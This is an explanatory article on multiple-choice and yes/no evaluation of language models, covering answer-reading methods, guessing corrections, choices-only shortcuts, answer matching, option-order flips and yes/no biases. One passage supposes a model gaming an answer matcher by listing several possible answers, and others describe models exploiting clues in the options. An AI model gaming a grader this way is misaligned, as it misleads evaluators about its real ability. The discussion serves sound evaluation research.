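# Multiple-choice and yes/no judgements by language models: what they measure, what they reveal, and how they work as feedback

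## What is a model asked to do when it picks an option or says yes or no?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers and companies often restrict the answers it may give. In a multiple-choice question, the model must pick one option from a fixed list. A yes/no question is a multiple-choice question with two options. A free-response question lists no options, so the model must produce the answer itself.

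The restriction exists mainly to make grading easy. Most questions can be answered correctly in many different wordings, and no grading program can list them all. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that multiple choice avoids this problem by leaving exactly one correct response, so the grader only has to compare letters. This also changes the task, because the model no longer has to generate a correct answer, only to tell one apart from a few wrong ones. It can sometimes do that without seeing the question.

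### Test-taker, respondent, judge

A model can reply "B" to quite different kinds of request. Often the request is a test question, such as "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?", with the options coal, oil, solar and natural gas. The reply is marked right or wrong against an answer key, which here gives solar.

Researchers also ask models survey questions, such as whether a city should spend its surplus on parks or on lower taxes. These questions have no answer key, and researchers treat the reply as a sign of what the model favours. If the options don't include "equal", "it depends" or "neither", the question is a forced choice. OpinionQA, a widely used set of survey questions, consists of items from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, reformatted as prompts.

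A judge model grades or compares the work of others. For example, it might receive a programming task and another model's code, and return a verdict of pass or fail. How hard this is depends on what else the judge is given. Chandak and colleagues distinguish judging without a reference answer from answer matching, in which the judge sees a reference answer and only has to decide whether the response agrees with it. Matching is usually easier, but not always. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, finding the loop in a response is simple, but deciding whether the response and the reference are the same network drawn differently can be difficult.

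Finally, the model may judge its own work, as when it writes code and is then asked whether the code is correct. Some systems use the verdict to guide another attempt, as in Reflexion, where a model retries a failed task using its own written notes on what went wrong. If the model misunderstood something when it wrote the code, the same misunderstanding can make its verdict wrong.

### How testers read the answer

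Each of these roles requires turning the model's output into a choice, and there are three common ways to do it.

One way to get a model's answer is to compare the probabilities of the option letters. The tester writes out the question and the lettered options, followed by "Answer:", and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The tester compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and records the most probable letter as the answer, so the model does not need to write anything. Suppose the model gives "C" a probability of 0.30, the other letters less, and "Sure" 0.55. The tester records C, although the model would most likely start its reply with "Sure" and might then give any answer.

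Another way to get a model's choice is to let it write a reply and then search the text. Reasoning models mostly require this approach because they write out their working before they answer, so their first token isn't the answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) told models to put the final answer inside a box command, then extracted it with a text-matching pattern. Extraction can fail when replies don't follow a set format. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that simple string matching assigned only 55% of replies to the option the model had chosen, while a small model trained for this task reached 99%.

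The remaining method doesn't use letters. The tester leaves out the list of options, appends each full option to the question in turn, and measures the probability the model assigns to that wording. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a man puts bread in a toaster and pushes down the lever, and the candidate endings include taking out the toast and watering the garden. The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer endings tend to have lower probabilities. Testers therefore divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, and the option with the highest average per token is taken as the model's answer.

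These readings can give very different results. Lee and colleagues scored 22 models on the same questions by letter and by full option. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by full option. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by full option. Lee and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference. Models learn to continue a passage by training on ordinary text, whereas a question such as "which of the following" makes little sense until the options are shown together.

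The letter a model rated most likely also didn't always match its written answer, at least in the models of early 2024. Wang and colleagues put 414 opinion questions to six models and compared the most likely letter with the answer the model then wrote. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the gap, but not all of it. The prompt's formatting also skewed the most likely letter. When the instructions contained a sample ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) added that written answers were also more stable when the wording of the prompt changed, and cautioned against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

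Someone who reads a model's answers must still decide what counts as a miss. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI sent any question the model refused to an older Claude model. The score was 93.18% with this method and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, though the model's knowledge of science was the same in both cases.

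### Chance, guessing and bits

A test-taker that picks at random among k options will be right 1/k of the time on average: 50% on yes/no questions, 25% with four options, 10% with ten. A raw score therefore needs a baseline beside it, and the classical correction for guessing supplies one. Assume that the test-taker knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives

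p = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A score of 70% with four options becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. The same 70% on yes/no questions becomes only 40%.

The correction makes some small differences look larger. On MMLU, which has four options, Wang and colleagues scored the smallest Llama 2 chat model at 41.0% from its text and 34.9% from its first token. Six points may not sound like much. After correction the figures are about 21% and 13%, so switching to the letter reading removes more than a third of the apparent knowledge. (This is rough, since some of the misses were refusals, and the formula treats every miss as an unlucky guess.)

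The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. A test-taker that never knows the answer to a four-option question, but can always rule out two wrong options, scores 50% on average by guessing between the other two. The formula converts that score to knowing a third of the answers. It also doesn't account for a model that leans towards "yes", or towards a particular letter, whatever the question.

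A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information, which is one bit for yes or no, two for four options and about 3.3 for ten. It carries that much only if every option was equally likely beforehand. A judge that passes 95% of what it sees gives about 0.29 bits per verdict, because the reader could have guessed most of the verdicts. The choice alone also doesn't show how confident the model is, because a model returns C whether it barely favours C or is certain of it.

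### From Kansas to GPQA

Schools adopted the format for much the same reason as AI laboratories. Historians often credit it to Frederick J. Kelly, an American educator who finished a dissertation on teachers' marks in 1914. According to Cathy Davidson, in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, Kelly objected that different teachers marked the same work differently and that marking took too long. Questions with one indisputable answer were meant to solve both problems. Kelly (1915) published the idea in Topeka in *The Kansas silent reading test*, and a journal article followed in February 1916. One item listed a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf, and told pupils to draw a line around any animal useful on a farm. A pupil who underlined the cow got no marks, just as an answer-extraction script can reject a model's correct answer because it is in the wrong format.

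Educators objected at the time that such tests rewarded memory for isolated facts and missed the reasoning that an essay shows, but the format still spread. Audrey Watters (Hack Education, 2015) traces its rise through the US Army, which tested about 1.7 million men in 1917 and 1918, to the scoring machine that IBM began selling in 1937.

Machine-reading research adopted the multiple-choice format in 2013 with MCTest, a set of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. Raman and colleagues say the reasons were that answers could be graded automatically and the exam format was familiar. MMLU followed in 2020, with 15,908 questions across 57 subjects. MMLU-Pro later raised the number of options from four to ten and dropped questions that were easy for most models. GPQA Diamond, from 2023, has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the hardest part of a set meant to be difficult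 to answer by searching the web. Developers relied heavily on such tests. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, three of the four datasets in the announcement were multiple-choice. Users seldom ask multiple-choice questions. Raman and colleagues cite a study of shared ChatGPT conversations that put the share at 7.2%.

By late 2026 the best models were scoring close to the maximum on these benchmarks. The results table in OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPQA Diamond scores of 96.0% for that model, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and between 92.6% and 94.6% for four other OpenAI and Anthropic models. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about seven questions out of 198. With so few questions, chance alone moves a score in this range by about a point and a half, so the table is of little use for ranking the six models.

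Also in September, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index, calling it "saturated". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave most of the weight in version 5 of the index to tests with private questions or answers. Many of these tests are long tasks in which the model works with files and tools.

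Newer tests still use yes-or-no judgements, but increasingly the grader makes them about the model's work. One coding test in the new index is scored on whether the maintainer of a software project would accept the model's change. A test of document reading has 1,275 separate criteria for good work and credits a task only if the response meets every criterion that applies to it.

### Three checks on reading more into an answer

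A single reply shows only that this model gave this output with this prompt and this way of reading its answer. People usually want to conclude something broader, such as that the model knows chemistry, prefers parks, or can tell good code from bad. Three checks help determine whether such a conclusion is justified.

One check is whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded or its options are reordered. Wang and colleagues showed each opinion question ten times with the options in a different order and scored how much the answers varied, with zero meaning the same option every time. Under the loosest instructions, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 1.19 when the answer was read from the first token and 0.41 when it was read from the text, so some of the apparent inconsistency came from how the answer was read. A current example is AA-Symmetry, a test in a separate Artificial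 Analysis index for models that make decisions. It moves or rewords the options, or negates the question, and checks whether the decision holds. Passing these checks is necessary but does not prove much, since a model with a firm misconception would pass too.

A stricter test of multiple choice is whether its grades agree with a different kind of measurement. Chandak and colleagues took difficult mathematics problems that exist both with and without options, and compared one small model's multiple-choice grades with a rule-based check of its free responses. On Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, multiple choice scored 0.26. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the matcher. Most of the multiple-choice errors gave credit for problems that the model could not solve without the options. The multiple-choice score can still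 be used to measure whether a model can pick out the right answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can produce one.

The last check is whether the answer predicts what the model will do elsewhere. Opinions read from the model's answer letter could fail this check. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to half of the opinion questions when it was free to write, so the letter method recorded opinions that a user of the model would often never have seen. Prediction matters most when a model is treated as a survey respondent, because no answer key can confirm its answers. If a model picks parks over tax cuts on a questionnaire, the natural test is to have it draft a budget and see whether the budget also favors parks.

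## How much of a multiple-choice score is knowledge of the answer?

A model can often pick the right answer from a list when it could not have produced that answer itself. A list of four options narrows the possible answers from every text the model could write to four, one of which is right. The model then only has to detect some difference between that option and the other three, and the difference may have nothing to do with the question.

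Chandak and colleagues point out that anyone who can check a single proposed answer can also do multiple choice, by checking each option in turn. But someone who is good at comparing four options may be unable to tell that all four are wrong. Being able to check answers also doesn't make it easy to produce one, since it could take a vast number of attempts to find one that passes. Sometimes producing an answer is easier than checking one. Anyone can write down two networks that differ, by giving one more links than the other, but telling whether two given networks differ can be very hard.

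One engineering question in MMLU-Pro asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume, reversibly and at constant temperature. The right answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Given only the question, Google's Gemma 3 27B left out the surroundings and calculated 2.89 joules per kelvin. Given the ten options as well, it made the same calculation and chose the nearest value, 3.2. A test-taker who knew no physics could have guessed the right answer by noticing that 0 was the only option without "J/K" after it.

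### Answering without the question

To find out how common such clues are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The last column below shows its choices-only accuracy after the usual correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
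|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The trained model found the right answer more often on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro.

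Attempts to remove the clues have also failed. In the original TruthfulQA, a test-taker could score well by choosing the odd one out, so a later version has a single wrong option. The small model's score of 83% was on that version. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, the scene-continuation test, but choices-only accuracy was higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

These figures show how much a model can learn to extract from the options, but an ordinary model may not rely on the same clues when it can read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

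Models can also answer some questions without other material that the test is meant to require. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave three models the questions and options from QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, but not the passages. At least two of the three models chose the correct answer on 49.7% of the questions, compared with 15.6% expected from guessing. For questions about videos, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy without the video.

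### Is it cheating to guess the question?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, dispute researchers' usual view that answering correctly without seeing the question is a flaw in the test or the model. They gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions with mostly four options. Letting the models reason first helped in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

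They then read 180 reasoning traces, the working that models write before answering, from three models on ARC. Some traces used shallow clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the question from the options. For example, if the options are coal, oil, solar and natural gas, three are non-renewable, so the question probably asks for a renewable source. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the hidden question in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

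This is a kind of reasoning, and it requires some of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. A model can't spot the renewable source without knowing which sources are renewable. Balepur and colleagues caution that a trace may not describe what actually led to the answer, and that the models may have seen some of the questions in training, although no guess reproduced a question word for word.

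The same doubt about memory applies to medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked twelve recent models to reconstruct hidden questions from their options, and another model judged whether each reconstruction matched. The best two models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. A model could do this by remembering the question or by inferring it from distinctive options, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Either way, this ability does not account for most of the scores, because each model answered between 56% and 71% of the questions correctly but could not reconstruct them.

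A high choices-only score means that a question isn't testing what its writer intended, though it doesn't prove that the model is ignorant. The remedy is often simple. One ARC question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right without seeing the question by picking the only object not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

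### Comparing the grades with free responses

The more direct test is to take the options away and see which questions the model can still answer. Agreement between the two sets of grades needs some care to measure. If a model gets 70% of questions right, a grader that passes everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's π, the measure that Chandak and colleagues used, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

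π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers the grader judges correctly. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of the share of answers the grader passes and the share that are correct. Suppose the grader passes 70% of answers, 70% are correct, and the grader judges 80% correctly. Then P_e is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and π is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

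The π values already given for multiple choice and answer matching come from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Two other grading methods fell between them when compared with the same rule-based check:

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately, and must get all of them right | 0.43 |
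| Judge model without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |

As a judge without a reference answer, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) did worse than a matcher about 400 times smaller. With the reference answer, it scored 0.98.

Judging the options separately gave Qwen2.5-7B an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the method's π was only 0.43, so it reached nearly the right total while crediting many of the wrong questions, which a comparison of average scores alone would not show.

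Rule-based checks don't work for answers in ordinary language, so one study had people grade free responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models that checked whether each response matched a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points, and the best model tested got 60% without them. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so that figure doesn't show how the best current models would do.

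Some models also changed rank. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell considerably, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rise. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), however, reports no change in the ranking of six models on 850 pairs of questions from one day's news, although accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without.

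Multiple-choice scores can understate the gap between two models even when the models rank in the same order without answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal paired a larger and a smaller model from each of six providers. The larger model led by 10.1 points on average with options and by 13.4 without. A hospital deciding whether a small model that runs on its own computers is good enough would underestimate how far it trails the larger one if it relied on the multiple-choice scores.

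### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks to see when the options affect scores, varying what the models saw while they reasoned. When a model worked through the question before seeing the options, then had to reply at once with a letter, its score was a fair proxy for its free-response performance. Models scored well above their free-response performance when they could see the options while reasoning, and most models with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points.

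Some of that gain is ordinary luck, so they subtract it:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is accuracy when the model sees the question and options, A_FT is free-response accuracy, and k is the number of options. A model that scores 80% with four options and 60% without them has E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

If the model knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, it should score 60% + 10% = 70%. It actually scored 80%, so on ten questions in every hundred, the options helped it in some way other than blind guessing.

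E can never exceed (1 − A_FT) × (k − 1)/k, which makes it awkward for comparing strong models with weak ones. OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the questions without options, so with four options its E could have been at most about 17 points. This may partly explain why fairly small reasoning models had the highest values.

Removing the options can also make a question unclear, because exam questions often rely on them to show what kind of answer is expected. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those that were clear and had a single answer without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal report no such filtering. The models they tested averaged 82.3% with options and 50.9% without, which gives an E of about 19 points if every question has four options. Some of those points probably come from questions that became vague, not from a lack of medical knowledge.

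Calculations with one numerical answer largely avoid this problem. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems in two ways. The models either chose from four options or wrote a program that computed the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. Across six models, the gap was 20 to 39 points when the multiple-choice scores were corrected for guessing and computed answers within 20% of the reference counted as correct.

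Part of that gap came from mistakes in the answer key. The researchers found faults in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems, and removing them narrowed the gap to between 12 and 27 points. Having to write a program could also have held some models back, but the stronger ones did about as well on a separate set of problems when they answered in prose. The replies show one way the options helped. A model would compute a value that was far off, find that it wasn't listed, and choose the nearest option, which was sometimes right.

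Raman and colleagues saw less of this. Choosing the nearest value explained about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with the options. Elimination and clues in the wording presumably explain much of the rest.

The advice to have a model reason before it sees the options is harder to follow with current reasoning models, because they usually start reasoning again once the options appear. Among the models tested, only the Qwen3 models avoided this problem, because they let the user switch reasoning off for the last step.

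### Harder lists

Raman and colleagues found that adding more wrong options, or better ones, does not reliably stop models from exploiting the options. Most models found this harder on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but they still beat chance without the question. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro, even after an adjustment for the number of options.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) raised the number of options to a hundred. Models had to find the one misspelt or wrongly spaced sentence in a list of Korean sentences. On the harder lists, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.8% with four options to 85.7% with a hundred. HyperCLOVA X Think, a Korean model, fell from 92.6% to 21.2%, and EXAONE 4.0 from 81.2% to 14.0%. The last two also favoured sentences near the top of the list. HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten sentences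 about 53 percentage points more often than the error was there.

A model's score can fall steeply as options are added even if it took no shortcuts with four, because each extra option is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model has a 2.5% chance of mistaking any given correct sentence for the error, and that these mistakes are independent. It will score about 93% when the error is listed with three correct sentences and 8% when it is listed with ninety-nine. HyperCLOVA X Think scored higher than that with a hundred options. Lee and Son take such falls as a sign that the four-option scores overstated what the models knew, which is too strong a conclusion. The test is still useful for jobs that involve searching through many similar items, but it covers only one task and 30 target sentences.

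Another fix, used by Eltahir and colleagues, is to take several of a benchmark's existing questions about the same passage, put all their options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Five four-option questions make a list of twenty options. Besides any wrong options that were easy to dismiss, the model must now rule out the correct answers to the other questions, which are plausible because they fit the same passage. The researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit".

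On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 95.5% to 92.3%, a credit of 3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 70.4% to 46.7%, a credit of 24. When unrelated answers filled the list, all the text models did at least as well as on the original questions, so the longer prompt didn't cause the drops. Strong models seem to have mostly recognised the right answer, while weak ones got more of their score by ruling out the others. The models in this study answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results don't contradict Raman and colleagues, who saw the largest gains when models reasoned over the options. Pooling largely preserved the text models' ranking, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order.

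Pooling makes the right answer harder to recognise, but it still shows the model that answer. A model that passes might therefore still fail to produce the answer on its own.

### When the right answer is missing

A model with knowledge of the answer should detect when that answer is missing from the options. In their "none of the above" tests, Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "No other option is correct" in one of every k questions. In the rest, they replaced a wrong option with this phrase, so a model gained nothing by always choosing it.

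Most models lost accuracy, typically between 2 and 15 points. When the new option was correct, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose it only 58% of the time and chose a wrong answer the other 42%. The model had no particular bias toward the new option, since it chose one of the ordinary options 94% of the time when the right answer was still among them.

The balance between the two kinds of replacement is important. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on several altered kinds of question. In the "none" version, that option always replaced the correct answer, so a model that chose it every time would have had a perfect score. One small medical model, MediPhi, improved on the Polish exams because it favoured "none".

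In other versions, the model had to give every correct statement or option, with no credit for a partial list. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones across these closed formats. Some of that drop reflects a harder task rather than the loss of lucky guesses, since naming every correct statement is harder than choosing one prepared combination.

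Listing "none" as an option also makes a large difference. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of every five correct answers from their pooled lists. The instructions allowed the model to write "none", but the list did not include it. Seven of the eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still answered 87% to 100% of the questions whose correct answer was missing. With "none" printed as an option in ordinary multiple choice, all eleven models answered such questions less often, at rates of 10% to 56%. Ten of them also rejected more questions that did have an answer. A printed "none" indicates that the answer may be missing, and people who use these systems rarely provide that hint.

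### The same options in a different order

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) ran the reordering check on four small models with knowledge questions, moving the options so that each appeared in every position. They counted a flip whenever a model did not choose the same answer in every arrangement. The share of questions with a flip ranged from 20% for GPT-4.1 mini to 55% for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and from 6% to 30% on the easier ARC questions.

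Llama 3.1 8B scored 59% on MMLU with the answer options in their original order, but it kept the same answer when the options were reordered on only about 45% of the questions. At least 14 points of its score therefore came from questions where another order would have changed its answer. Reordering the options may hardly change the total score, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong.

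A model can flip without preferring a particular letter. Hanna and Feng measured that preference separately, by comparing how often the model was right when the correct answer was in each position. When Llama reasoned before answering, the imbalance between positions fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the model still flipped on 53% of questions. It had mostly stopped favouring certain positions but was still uncertain about many answers. A model can also flip less often without becoming more accurate. GPT-4.1 mini did so when it wrote a free response first and then matched it to an option, and its accuracy barely changed.

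A careless prompt can distort a score more than the order of the options does. An earlier evaluation of the Polish exams included a sample answer in its instructions. When Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted replies to the permitted letters, the average score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, so the earlier multiple-choice score had been far too low.

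### What answer matching cannot grade

Answer matching avoids most of these problems and need not cost more than multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer replies when given answer options, because they often solve the problem first and then go through the list. The extra text cost about as much as running a second model to do the matching, and sometimes more.

The method needs a reference answer that covers every correct response, which rules out most translation, summarising, programming and proof writing, where good answers can differ completely. Requiring a single clear answer also changes what an exam covers. Filtering MMLU-Pro for such questions removed many of those in law, history and psychology, while subjects with numerical answers were less affected.

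Specialised answers can also be hard to match. Lasik and colleagues had medical experts grade free responses to the Polish exams and compared their grades with those of a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's κ, a measure similar to Scott's π. The model passed 270 of the 743 answers, and the experts passed 220. The model tended to check for overlap with the reference and miss errors elsewhere, including medical terms that don't exist. The task was also harder than matching, because the reference was sometimes only one of several acceptable answers and the judge had to decide whether a different one was correct.

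It is also unclear how reliable answer matching would be if developers trained their models to score well on it. Chandak and colleagues instructed the matcher to accept responses that contain more than the reference answer, including additional correct answers. A model might exploit this by listing several possible answers in case the matcher accepts one. They did not test for this, but suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would arouse suspicion.

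## What besides the question moves a yes or no?

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. For example, some people who would answer "bad" to "Is the weather good or bad?" will answer "yes" to "Is the weather good?" *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10%. Guides to survey design advise against agree/disagree questions because of this bias. Acquiescence is one kind of response bias, which is a tendency to favour a word, letter, position or kind of verdict regardless of the question's content.

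Language models learn from human writing, so they could have picked up the same habit. To find out, Braun gave five models 7,602 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, and worded each question in several ways. The neutral wording included both options, as in "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." Other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

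Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The answers in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The yes/no format did change the English answers. GPT-4o rejected 1,265 of the 3,394 statements when the question named both options, and 2,145 when it had to answer yes or no.

The evidence that the word itself is responsible is weaker. For the "disagree" wording, Braun compared the number of "no" answers, which accept the statement, with the number of neutral answers that reject it. An unbiased model that accepted most statements would show a rise on that comparison. Comparing "agree" with "disagree" is fairer. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them for each statement, so half of its answers to the pair should be "yes". The table gives the English counts, with the last column calculated from them.

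| Model | Rejects the statement, both options named | Rejects it by "no" to "agree?" | Rejects it by "yes" to "disagree?" | Share of "yes" over the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,115 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 1,978 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 837 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,105 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 1,977 | 1,918 | 49% |

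On this comparison, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. All five rejected more statements under each yes/no wording than under the neutral one, perhaps partly because the neutral wording always listed the accepting option first.

### The same dilemma, asked both ways

The evidence for a pull towards "no" is stronger for moral questions. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Language models often answer "no" to both questions, which is contradictory.

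*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people on questions of this kind. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, and thirteen set the greater good against a moral rule. In those thirteen, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

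If every question asks "Do you act?", a preference for doing nothing and a preference for the word "no" produce the same answer. To separate them, the second study, with 474 people, included logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas in which "no" meant acting. The models had both biases, and most of them changed their advice when the wording changed.

A third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

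*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) also describes how the researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning had neither, nor did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. So chatbot fine-tuning apparently produced the biases in this family of models, though fine-tuning doesn't always produce them. One possible reason is that people who rate chatbot replies usually see one answer at a time, so they can't notice that the model would have given the opposite advice if the user had phrased the question the other way around.

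### Separating ability from bias

When the questions have an answer key, signal detection theory can separately measure how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it says yes. Psychologists have long used it for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise.

Suppose a judge model must say whether a program is correct. Its hit rate H is the share of correct programs that it passes. Its false-alarm rate F is the share of faulty programs that it passes. The function z turns each rate into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.26) = −0.64. Two numbers then describe the judge:

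d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of how good each program is. These impressions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for correct programs and one for faulty ones. The judge says yes whenever the impression is above some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, so a higher value means better discrimination. The cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the centres is c, and a negative value means the judge leans towards yes.

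Here are two judges with almost the same d′:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 74% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 26% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| c | −0.64 | 0 |
| Accuracy if half the programs are correct | 70% | 74% |
| Accuracy if 90% are correct | 86% | 74% |
| Accuracy if 10% are correct | 54% | 74% |

X and Y are about equally good at telling correct programs from faulty ones, but Y looks better on balanced items. X looks far better when most programs are correct and far worse when most are faulty. Comparing them by accuracy alone would mainly reflect the share of correct programs in the test.

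The two problems also need different fixes. If X's operator can read the probability X assigns to "yes", they can require a higher one before counting the answer as a pass. This moves the cut-off without retraining the model, but no cut-off will raise d′.

In Braun's legal questions, whether rejecting more items helps accuracy also depends on which errors the model already makes. On one set of contract clauses, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted only nine items under the neutral wording, so a format that made it reject more could fix few mistakes and would mostly add new ones. On another set, Mistral wrongly accepted 40 items, and rejecting more improved its accuracy.

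Signal detection requires known right answers. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so researchers have to look for contradictions between a model's own answers.

### Approve, oppose and the order of the words

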